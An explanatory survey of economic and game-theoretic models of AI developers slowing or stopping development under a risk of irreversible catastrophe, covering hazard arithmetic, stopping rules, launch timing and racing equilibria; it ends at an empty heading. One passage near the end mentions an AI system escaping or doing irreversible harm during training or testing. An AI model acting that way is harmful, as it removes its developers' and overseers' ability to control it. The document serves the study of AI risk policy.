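# Strategic restraint by AI developers facing an irreversible catastrophe at an unknown time

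## What kind of catastrophe is meant, and what counts as restraint?

Developers of advanced AI earn more as their systems become more capable, but greater capability may also cause a catastrophe that permanently ends those earnings, at a date nobody knows. Strategic restraint means that developers advance capability more slowly than they could, or stop, because of that danger. It is strategic because each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. Most of the research comes from economists who use game theory, the mathematics of such choices. It became more relevant to practice in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down.

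In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers. Each one's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The frontier is the capability of whichever developer is ahead, and every advance of it may set off an event that ends both developers' profits. A developer that stops keeps the income from what it has already built, but its rival may pull ahead, and the rival's next advance can still end both developers' profits.

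Writers define the catastrophe differently. Fudenberg and Koh mean the extinction of the industry. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, mean a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. These outcomes are equivalent for a developer that cares only about its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume such developers in a second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the developers also cared about harm to others.

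Whether a disaster counts as a catastrophe in this report depends more on whether it is permanent than on how it happens. In *Endangered aquifers*, Tsur and Zemel (2002) distinguish irreversible events, which make a water reserve useless, from reversible ones, which are expensive to clean up but allow pumping to continue. An AI accident that leaves its developer with a large fine and a bad year is reversible, so it is not a catastrophe in this sense.

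### The arithmetic of an unknown date

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at a given moment, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan works through an example with a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk matters only if no catastrophe has happened before then. The gap widens with time. After ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and the probability is 70 percent, whereas adding up the monthly risks would give an impossible 120 percent.

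The formula can also be used to find the cumulative hazard H from the probability of catastrophe. A 75 percent probability leaves a one-in-four chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, about 1.386. (Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example of full-speed development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a judgment rather than a measurement.) Halving that cumulative hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. When the danger is large, halving the hazard can reduce the probability by much less than half.

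Hazards from separate sources also add up. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example of a limit. If five companies each stayed exactly at that limit, and their risks were separate, the cumulative hazard over a year would be 0.6, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

### From an unknown date to an unknown threshold

People who fear a loss of control often think AI will stay manageable until it reaches some unknown level of capability, rather than until some unknown date. The same mathematics applies to both.

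Let F(x) be the probability that the danger threshold lies at or below capability x, and let f(x) be the corresponding density. A developer that has reached x unharmed knows that the threshold lies higher, which had probability 1 − F(x) at the outset. The chance that it lies in the next small stretch dx was f(x)dx. Dividing the second by the first gives the hazard at capability x:

f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

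This is a hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying it by the speed of development gives the hazard per unit of time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has not stopped gains one unit of capability per unit of time, so the two hazards are numerically equal.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units of capability. The first unit carries a 1 percent risk. If the developer reaches 50 without crossing the threshold, the hazard is 2 percent per unit, and at 90 it is 10 percent, because the threshold must lie in the range that remains. A constant hazard instead assumes an exponentially distributed threshold, so the next unit is always as dangerous as the last.

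Resource economists studied this kind of threshold long before anyone applied it to AI. Pumping a coastal aquifer faster than rain refills it lowers the water level, and below some level seawater may flow in. Tsur and Zemel observe that a manager who knew that level could easily avoid the damage by stopping the pumping just short of it. In a related paper, *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, they derive the hazard for a stock that falls toward its threshold instead of rising. The hazard per unit of time is the danger per unit of stock multiplied by the speed at which the stock shrinks, so it is zero if the stock stops shrinking.

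### What survival reveals

That last feature limits the equivalence between an unknown threshold and an unknown date. The two can produce the same hazard while a developer keeps advancing, but they can differ once it stops. If the catastrophe strikes the moment capability crosses the threshold, a developer that has reached level 50 unharmed knows that every level up to 50 is safe, and it can stay there forever. If merely having systems at level 50 is dangerous, a year without catastrophe doesn't prove that the level is safe, and the next year carries the same risk.

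Two traditions in economics make opposite assumptions about what is known: one assumes that the catastrophe is certainly on its way, and the other that it has certainly not begun. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, observe that the choice between them looks harmless because economists in both traditions use a hazard rate. Their own model covers the cases in between by putting a delay between the trigger and the disaster. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where the first crack is the trigger and the ice breaks later. Unlike the skater, who can see the crack, the planner in their model cannot see the trigger. An AI system with a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed would be such a case.

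When there is a delay between triggering a catastrophe and its arrival, survival is evidence that none has been triggered, but the strength of that evidence depends on when the risks were taken. Liski and Salanié call the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past". This probability falls as time passes without disaster or new steps. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two paths to the same level. Survival is reassuring if the level was reached long ago, but it is almost no evidence if the climb was steep and recent.

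Reassurance can come slowly. For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the latest advance crossed the threshold, and that after a crossing the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate, taking two years on average. One month without a catastrophe lowers the 20 percent to 19.3, a year lowers it to 13, and four years lower it to about 3. If a developer releases a stronger model every few months, its clean record is mostly evidence that its old models are safe.

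### Risk from advancing and risk from staying

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and step risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Step risk comes from advancing to a new level of capability and ends when the advance ends. State risk comes from having systems of a given capability and accumulates for as long as one has them. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each stretch is dangerous whether the party climbs it quickly or slowly, and each night high on the mountain is dangerous even if the party goes no higher.

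A pause removes step risk while it lasts but leaves state risk running. Slowing down postpones step risk and adds to the total state risk. Suppose a gain in capability carries a total step hazard of 0.3, state hazard is 0.01 a month, and full speed takes a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.42, which means a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed the same gain takes two years. Step hazard is still 0.3, but total state hazard doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, and the chance of catastrophe along the way rises to 42 percent. After the first twelve months, the slower developer has faced a risk of only 24 percent, because it has taken half of the step. Slowing down reduces the total risk on the way to a given capability only if the later steps, or the time between them, become safer than they would have been.

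Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from AI is of each kind. *Racing to Ruin* includes only step risk, so in its model halting progress at the frontier ends the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a single spike of risk, but adds that delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers from other sources. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to the common assumption in research on growth and catastrophe that stagnation is perfectly safe, since it is not safe if any risky technology already exists.

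*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a form of state risk that a pause can eliminate. The hazard depends on how far the frontier is above a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. Crossing this threshold starts the risk but does not itself trigger the disaster, unlike crossing the danger threshold described above. The safety threshold rises steadily, so during a pause above it the hazard stays positive but shrinks, reaching zero when safety catches up. If safety progresses at half the top speed of development, six months of racing beyond the threshold requires a six-month pause to bring the hazard back to zero. If safety progresses at a tenth of the top speed, the pause must last four and a half years.

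### Forms of restraint

In *Racing to Ruin*, the only form of restraint is to stop permanently, which is a grave decision because a developer that stops can never respond if its rival continues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer can pause and later resume, or choose any speed between zero and the maximum. Racing means advancing at the maximum speed, while pacing means advancing only as fast as safety progresses. In that model, a frontier that keeps advancing exactly along the safety threshold incurs no risk.

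Restraint can also mean moving resources to safety research. Gan describes a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In his numerical scenario, the laboratory at full speed gives half to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A pause in capability research looks the same from outside however the laboratory uses its computing power, because capability stands still either way. If all of it goes to customers, the laboratory learns nothing more about safety during the pause. If the half previously used for capability research goes to safety research, safety's share rises from 5 to 55 percent.

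There is no sharp boundary between slowing down and moving resources. In the AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares, at least 70 percent of computing power goes to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, which is a severe slowdown. If a developer instead takes the computing power for extra safety research from its customers' share, it loses revenue but does not slow down. It is then restrained only in the sense that it could have used that computing power to go faster.

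### Discounting and equilibrium

Whether restraint is worthwhile for a developer depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount rate r, so that a profit arriving at time t counts for e^(−rt) of its face value today. The developer collects that profit only if it survives until t, which has probability e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard up to t. The profit therefore counts for e^(−rt−H) of its face value. When the hazard rate is constant, it adds to r, and Guillouet and Martimort call the sum the effective discount rate.

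With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a steady profit that lasts forever is worth 20 times its yearly amount. If a catastrophe that would end the profit has a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, or 12 percent a year, that value falls to 5.9 times the yearly amount, a loss of 71 percent. With a discount rate of 30 percent, the same hazard reduces the value from 3.3 times the yearly amount to 2.4 times, a loss of 29 percent. An impatient developer therefore has less to lose from a catastrophe, because it already places little value on the later profits that the catastrophe would end.

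A developer's best choice can depend on what its rival does, so the analysis uses the idea of equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no developer gains by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, two developers may race even though both would prefer that both slow down, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

Much depends on whether developers can respond to past conduct, as history-dependent strategies allow. A developer with a Markov strategy considers only the current state, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* means both firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. Suppose that a rival ran ahead last year, then waited, and that both firms are now level on the safety threshold. A developer with a Markov strategy acts as if the rival had never run ahead. Under a "grim trigger", which is history-dependent, a developer paces until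 anyone stops pacing and then races forever, so it would already be racing. Markov strategies can still punish a rival to a degree while it is ahead, because the gap between the firms is part of the current state.

The corresponding equilibria are Markov perfect and subgame perfect. In both, no developer can gain by deviating from its strategy after any course of events, including those the strategies would never produce. This requirement rules out bluffs, which are tempting when the punishment is a race because a developer that carries out the threat exposes itself to the same catastrophe as the offender. The threat therefore deters only if racing against a racing rival would by then be in the developer's own interest.

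## When would a developer with no rival hold back?

A developer without rivals can stop whenever it likes and keep the income from what it has built. Suppose first that the only danger is step risk, so the hazard ends when development ends. Capability grows by one unit a year. At capability t, the developer earns a profit of π(t) a year and faces a hazard rate of λ(t). The discount rate is r. If the developer stops at t, it earns π(t) every year forever, which is worth π(t)/r.

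Now suppose it goes on for a short time dt before stopping. Its yearly profit rises by π′(t)dt, where π′ is the rate at which profit grows, and that increase is worth π′(t)dt/r. In exchange it runs a risk of λ(t)dt of losing everything, which costs it λ(t)dt × π(t)/r on average. The gain exceeds the loss if

π′(t)/π(t) > λ(t).

The developer continues while the percentage growth of its profit exceeds the hazard rate, and stops when the two are equal. Fudenberg and Koh derive this rule for a monopolist and show that two competing firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would.

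If π(t) = 1 + t, each year of development adds the same amount of profit. The first year doubles the profit, but the year starting at t = 9 adds only a tenth. With a constant hazard of 0.1, the developer stops at t = 9. With a constant hazard of 0.2, it stops at t = 4, where its profit is 5 and one more year would add a fifth.

This developer is not very cautious. By t = 9 it has accumulated a hazard of 0.9, which means a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the gamble is worth 74 to it at the outset, whereas stopping at once is worth 20. If the hazard per step, λ, doubles, the developer stops at t = 4, and the total risk falls only to 55 percent. The cumulative hazard at the stopping point in this example is 1 − λ. A technology that is safer per step therefore leads to slightly more danger overall, because the developer goes much further with it.

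The rule also applies when the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units of capability. The hazard at capability t is then 1/(100 − t), and with the same profits the developer stops at 49.5 units, after accepting a 49.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

### What the rule depends on

Whether a developer with no rival holds back depends heavily on how its profit grows. If profit grows by a constant percentage and the hazard is flat, the developer either never starts or never stops. A firm whose profit doubles every year, and would stay level if development stopped, accepts any hazard below 0.69 a year. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe is 50% each year, and the firm breaks even because doubling the profit exactly offsets halving the chance of keeping it. A large profit does not by itself make a developer reckless, and it can make the developer more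 careful, since there is more to lose and the next step adds proportionally less.

A developer's attitude to risk also affects when it stops. The developer above cares only about average profit. If it instead valued profit by its square root, so that quadrupling the profit was only twice as good, the percentage gain from each step would halve. At a hazard of 0.1, it would stop at t = 4 rather than t = 9, and the total risk would fall from 59 to 33 percent.

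The discount rate does not affect the rule. An impatient developer places less value on both the profits that a catastrophe would end and the extra profits from further development. Both last forever, so impatience reduces their value by the same proportion.

This changes if research costs money, say 1 a year while it continues. At a hazard of 0.1, a developer with a discount rate of 5 percent stops at t = 8.5, and one with a discount rate of 30 percent stops at t = 6. More impatient developers stop sooner here because research is an investment, and impatient people invest less.

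### When the danger remains after stopping

Suppose instead that the danger is state risk, so the hazard λ(t) continues after the developer settles at capability t. Because a constant hazard adds to the discount rate, settling is then worth

V(t) = π(t) / (r + λ(t)).

If the developer goes on for a short time, it earns the same profit and faces the same hazard in that time as if it had stopped. The only thing that changes is the level at which it can settle afterwards. It should therefore continue while V is rising, which means while

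π′(t)/π(t) > λ′(t) / (r + λ(t)).

Here λ′ is the rate at which the hazard increases with capability. Fudenberg and Koh give this rule in the conclusion of their paper, as an extension of their model with two firms. The algebra is the same for a single developer.

The level of the hazard no longer gives the developer a reason to stop. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 a year at every level of development, so that the catastrophe arrives after two years on average. Then λ′ is zero and stopping would not make the developer safer, so it continues for as long as development adds any profit.

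Raising the whole hazard curve can even prolong development. With π(t) = 1 + t again, a hazard of 0.001t² and a discount rate of 5 percent, the developer stops at t = 6.1 if the hazard persists after stopping. Adding 0.05 to the hazard at every level delays the stop to t = 9.0. Under step risk, the same addition makes the developer stop earlier, at t = 7.9 instead of 9.7. Fudenberg and Koh describe developers in the persistent case as having "nothing left to lose". The higher hazard has already destroyed much of the value of the future, so they lose little if it rises further.

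A developer facing persistent risk therefore has to stop before the hazard rises. For example, at a discount rate of 5 percent, a developer that earns 10 a year with no hazard has a future worth 200. If its next step would permanently raise the hazard to 0.5, its annual profit would have to jump from 10 to 110 to compensate, so it stays where it is. If it takes the step by mistake and can't undo it, its future is worth 18, and under the same rule it should keep going from then on.

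How far this applies to AI depends on whether developers can withdraw a dangerous system or make it safer after they stop. If they can, stopping lowers the risk of catastrophe, and a high hazard is again a reason to stop.

### Hazards that a developer cannot influence

The extra 0.05 in the last example did not depend on anything the developer did. Such a hazard has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate for a developer that cannot escape it.

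The same distinction applies to a manager of an aquifer. If an earthquake may ruin the aquifer, saving water does not make the earthquake less likely, and the manager may never get to use the saved water. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the right to one extra unit of water every year is worth about 33 units today. A 2 percent yearly chance of an earthquake lowers that to 20, so the manager has more reason to pump now. If the danger is that seawater will flow into the aquifer, saving water reduces the risk, and the manager has a reason to pump less.

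Environmental economists have long studied hazards of the second kind. Gan traces his model to work by Cropper (1976), Clarke and Reed (1994), Tsur and Zemel (1996) and Polasky and colleagues (2011), in which the probability of catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls. He adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

To see what an unavoidable hazard does to a developer, consider one that has finished a powerful system but not yet released it. Release would multiply its profit tenfold, but might cause a catastrophe at that moment. Safety research reduces this risk by 10 percent of its current value each year. Waiting therefore makes the release safer and postpones the larger profit. If release multiplies profit by Q and the risk falls at a continuous rate s, the developer should release once the risk is down to

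(1 − 1/Q) × r/(r + s).

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the developer releases at a risk of 29 percent. If it also faces a hazard of 5 percent a year from something it cannot affect, such as a war, it releases at a risk of 44 percent. At a discount rate of 30 percent, it releases at 67 percent. Impatience makes the developer hastier here, whereas it led to restraint when development cost money. An impatient developer is less willing to give something up now for a later benefit, which is what waiting requires here.

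Developers may also fail to recognise that they can influence a hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) discusses a formula in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety spending. A planner who knows the formula can offset the danger of growth by spending more on safety. If the two effects are equally strong, doubling safety spending makes up for doubling consumption. The paper considers an economy run by a highly capable AI, which would normally account for the risk of extinction. If the AI's values became fixed before it realised that consumption raises the risk, it might underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

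### Could faster development be safer?

So far, the developer has cared about its profits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead consider the probability that civilization never suffers an existential catastrophe. They argue that concern for long-term survival usually favours faster technological progress.

The 2024 version of their paper starts with pure state risk. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and civilization passes through the levels in order. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative hazard. Staying forever at any level with a hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Even at a tenth of a percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is 63 percent. The paper gives the example of a setback that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but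 humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If the hazard never falls toward zero fast enough, catastrophe is certain and faster progress usually cannot make things worse. If it falls fast enough, faster progress makes the safe period arrive sooner. Either way, slowing down for the sake of survival would be a mistake.

A self-interested developer might reach the same conclusion. Suppose it earns 10 a year, faces a persistent hazard of 10 percent a year, and has a discount rate of 5 percent. Staying put is worth 67. If it goes ahead, it must first cross a stretch where the hazard is 20 percent a year and profit is still 10. After that, profit rises to 20 and the hazard falls to 1 percent. If the crossing takes five years, going ahead is worth 124, despite a 63 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If it takes ten years, going ahead is worth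 64, so the developer stays put. The stopping rule above would miss the five-year opportunity because it is based only on the next step, and the first steps make things worse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that advanced technology could become safe because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a planner can reduce the hazard by forgoing some of the consumption that technology makes possible. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the technology level times the square of the fraction of possible consumption that people actually consume. If technology improves fourfold, the planner can halve that fraction and keep the hazard constant, and consumption still doubles. With a slightly larger sacrifice, people become both richer and safer. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the hazard may first rise and then fall.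 Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop. Even the expectation of faster growth can lower the hazard today, because a better future is worth more protection.

This argument holds only if the planner responds to danger in time. A lone developer would respond only to the extent that the danger threatened its own profits. It would ignore the potential losses to the rest of the world, which in this model are most of the reason for spending on safety.

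A second assumption, that everything affecting safety speeds up together, matters even more for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the hazard is the technology level times a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is calendar time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress is fatal here because the safety factor depends only on calendar time. If AI capability can accelerate while testing, laws and institutions cannot, the counterexample describes AI better than the main model does.

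The result also weakens when the danger comes from advancing. If the risk of each step is fixed, only forgoing steps reduces it, whatever the speed. If haste makes each step more dangerous, there is a safest speed. Suppose a stretch of capability takes one year at normal speed, and state hazard is 0.1 a year. Step hazard is also 0.1 a year at normal speed, but it quadruples when speed doubles. The cumulative hazard over the stretch is then 0.2 at normal speed and 0.25 at either half or double speed.

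In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, and that below this rate there is no conflict between consumption and safety. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has dangerous technology, but we can't tell from it whether AI companies are currently moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

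### Waiting for a safer launch

If development should stop or pause at some point, doing so early gives researchers more time before the dangerous systems exist, while doing so late lets them study those systems directly.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Launching carries a one-off risk that falls with time, while waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, the background hazard. The best time to launch is when the annual percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the annual background hazard. For example, if that chance is 80 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, it is growing by 1.25 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard is 1 percent a year but not if it is 2 percent. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational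 gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how large those gambles can become. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and asks what would maximise their remaining years of life. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97 percent.

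The calculation changes if people can wait. Bostrom assumes that people die at a rate of 1/40 a year before the launch and 1/1,400 after it, and that safety research reduces the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. His formula for the best launch date implies a level of risk at which to launch, which depends on how fast safety improves but not on the initial risk.

| Launch risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
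|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when safety research is moderately effective, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing and a short wait is enough if it achieves a lot. A wait of 9.4 years would reduce the launch risk from 50 to 19 percent, but about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die of other causes in that time.

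How long to wait depends heavily on who is choosing. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the average person's wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

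Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects moderate safety progress until people can build the superintelligence, rapid progress for some months once researchers can examine the actual system, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up the early work can even be beneficial, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

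Tests during the pause can make a fixed launch date unnecessary. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of failing each test, and one with a 99 percent risk almost always fails. Such tests quickly expose a very dangerous system, but they are poor at telling moderate risks apart. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10 or 20 percent. Passing five tests in a row raises the chance that it is the safer kind only from 50 to 64 percent.

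### How much of the case for haste survives?

Bostrom's case for haste depends mostly on the assumption that success would extend average life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If success would extend it to only 60, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 33 percent. In the timing model, with an initial risk of 50 percent and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the best wait increases from 9.4 to 19.5 years.

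The ethical assumption matters as much. Someone who also values future generations has far more to lose from extinction and much less to gain from an early launch, since those generations could still benefit from a late one. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays can be justified from that point of view. In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left the perspective of minimising existential risk for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

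Bostrom says the probability of extinction in his model can also stand for the fraction of people who die at launch. Because the model averages over existing people, the same arithmetic would make it acceptable to kill almost 97 percent of humanity for certain if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept a shared gamble with the same average life expectancy would reject that trade.

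The background death rate gives an AI company little reason to rush, because the company doesn't lose profits when people die of old age, at least not directly. Its discount rate may give it a stronger reason. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the developer in the earlier example released its system at a risk of 67 percent, although it had no rival and would lose everything in a catastrophe.

The case for pausing late also depends on AI causing no catastrophe before launch. If a system can escape or do irreversible harm during training or testing, developers face part of the risk before the pause begins. They must also recognise when to begin it. If they don't know where the dangerous level lies, they may pass it while still developing at full speed, and a pause after that can help only if there is still time to prevent the catastrophe.

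## How far do rivals go before they stop for good?

A developer cannot end the danger by stopping if its rival continues. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two rival firms push the frontier before both have stopped.

Both firms start at capability zero and gain one unit a year until they stop for good. A firm that is behind adds nothing to the hazard. The hazard never falls as the frontier rises, and it ends when both firms have stopped. Each firm knows the hazard curve and sees immediately when the other stops.

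The results also depend on the assumption that a rival's progress does not lower the percentage by which another step would raise a firm's profit, though it may lower the profit itself. This is plausible if customers move to the better product, since a firm level with its rival has more customers left to win than one far ahead.

### Two firms and one prize

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. Two firms divide a prize of 1 a year, and firm i's share is

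e^(t_i) / (e^(t_i) + e^(t_j)),

where t_i is its own capability and t_j is its rival's. Economists call this a logit share. Firms that are level get half each, and a lead of one unit gives the leader 73 percent. The hazard is 0.1t a year when the frontier is at t. The profits are the simplest case of a contest that Fudenberg and Koh use themselves, and the example meets all their assumptions.

With this formula, the percentage gain from continuing equals the rival's share of the prize. If its rival stands still, a firm with half the prize can raise its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, while a firm with 90 percent can raise it at only 10 percent.

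The lower bound on the frontier is the level where a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh define a monopolist as a firm whose rival is stuck at level zero. In this example, it starts with half the prize and wins the rest by pulling ahead. Its percentage gain at level t is 1/(e^t + 1), and it stops at t = 1.63, where that gain falls to the hazard rate. The cumulative hazard up to level t is 0.05t², so the chance of catastrophe by the time it stops is about 12 percent.

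The upper bound is the level at which a firm stops if it wrongly assumes that its rival's technology will stay at its current level. Fudenberg and Koh describe this mistake in a later version of the paper. Suppose both firms are at level t. The mistaken firm expects its next step to win customers at a rate of 50 percent a year, because it doesn't expect the rival to take the same step. It therefore continues until the hazard reaches 0.5, at t = 5. The cumulative hazard is then 1.25 and the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent.

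Stopping at once would be best for the two firms together. Their profits always add up to 1, so more capability brings them no extra money in total and only adds risk. At a discount rate of 5 percent, half the prize forever is worth 10. The discount rate affects neither bound, but it does affect what each outcome is worth:

| Outcome | Levels at which the firms stop | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the first to stop | Value to the other |
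|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 0 and 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| One stops at once, the other when it likes | 0 and 1.63 | 12% | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| One chooses when to stop first, the other responds | 2.7 and 3.4 | 43% | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Both stop at the upper bound | 5 and 5 | 71% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Neither ever stops | none | 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An understanding to stop at once would not hold by itself. If a firm sees its rival stop at zero, its best choice is to continue to 1.63, where it has 84 percent of the prize. Even with a 12 percent chance of losing everything on the way, continuing is worth 14.5 to the firm, compared with 10 for stopping at zero too.

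### Why neither firm passes the upper bound

Once both firms have reached level 5 unharmed, stopping together is worth 10 to each, while racing forever is worth 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh work backward from the choice of the last firm still running to prove that both firms stop there.

A firm at level 5 stops immediately if its rival has already stopped at level 5 or lower. The rival has at most half the prize, so the firm can gain at most 50 percent a year, and the hazard is already 0.5 and rising.

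Now suppose both firms are still running at level 5. If one stops, the other sees it, becomes the last firm running, and stops too. So by stopping, a firm gets half the prize and ends the danger. Advancing is worth most to a firm if its rival stays at level 5, and even then it isn't worth the risk. Each firm therefore prefers to stop at 5, and neither goes further in any equilibrium.

The same argument works with more firms, because each time one stops, the argument applies again to those that remain. But more firms raise the upper bound. If five firms shared the prize by the same formula, each would have a fifth of it when they were tied and could gain at 80 percent a year. The upper bound would then be 8, and the chance of catastrophe by that level is 96 percent.

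The lower bound follows from the assumption about profits. The last firm still running faces a rival at level zero or above, so its percentage gain is at least as large as the monopolist's, and it won't stop before the monopolist would. The two firms also can't plan to stop together any earlier, because each would do better by continuing alone after the other stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh find only two patterns between the bounds. Either both firms stop together at the upper bound, or they stop at different levels, with the leader below that bound. In the example, one equilibrium of the second kind always arises if one firm is certain that its rival will wait. That firm stops at 2.7, and its rival goes on to 3.4. The firm that stops first gets only 34 percent of the prize, but its early stop shortens the race, because a rival that is ahead of a weaker firm has less left to win and stops sooner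 than it would against an equal.

In the example, a developer does worse by stopping first at any level below 2.7 than by waiting until 2.7, whatever its rival plans. The frontier therefore reaches at least 3.4 in every equilibrium at this discount rate, and the chance of catastrophe is between 43 and 71 percent. The monopolist's 12 percent is a valid lower bound, but it greatly understates the risk under competition here.

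Below the upper bound of level 5, a firm wants to continue even when it knows that its rival has stopped, so an agreement to stop there needs enforcement. From level 5 onward, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so they need only to see each other's decisions and trust each other's judgment.

### What makes the race longer

In Fudenberg and Koh's contests, γ measures how strongly market shares respond to a lead, and the prize grows with a firm's capability at rate β. In one case, where β is 0.1 and the hazard is 0.2e^(0.4t), raising γ from 1 to 2 moves the upper bound on where firms stop for good from 2.7 to 4.3. The chance of catastrophe by that level rises from 63 to 89 percent. The lower bound falls from 1.2 to 1.1, because when γ is high, a firm far ahead of its rival already has almost all the customers.

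Rivals stop much sooner in the paper's second market, where two firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and capability lowers its costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5 and the paper's baseline numbers, the bounds on the stopping point are 0.51 and 0.59, so the chance of catastrophe by the time both firms stop is between 23 and 25 percent. Both bounds fall as the market grows. If stronger demand raised the paper's measure of market size from 5 to 9, the firms would stop at once, because firms with large profit margins gain proportionally less from a further cut in costs.

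Rivalry doesn't widen the gap between the bounds if a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit without changing the percentage gain from the firm's own progress. Suppose a firm's profit is e^(0.5t_i − 0.25t_j) and the hazard is again 0.1t. Each firm's own progress always raises its profit by 50 percent a year, so both stop at 5, as the monopolist would. But when they advance together, each firm's profit grows by only 25 percent a year, so they would jointly do best to stop at 2.5. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 71 percent to 27 percent.

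A greater hazard lowers both bounds. If the hazard in the logit example doubles to 0.2t, the upper bound falls from 5 to 2.5, and the chance of catastrophe by that point falls from 71 to 46 percent. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a higher shared risk does not deter racing, and rational actors deploy in more situations where deployment has a negative expected value.

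The papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer keeps if it holds back. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so a developer that lets its rival win keeps almost nothing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms already earn profits, which they keep if both stop. How well their result applies to AI therefore depends on whether the company with the second-best model still has a good business, which their paper does not estimate.

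### When a stop is hard to see

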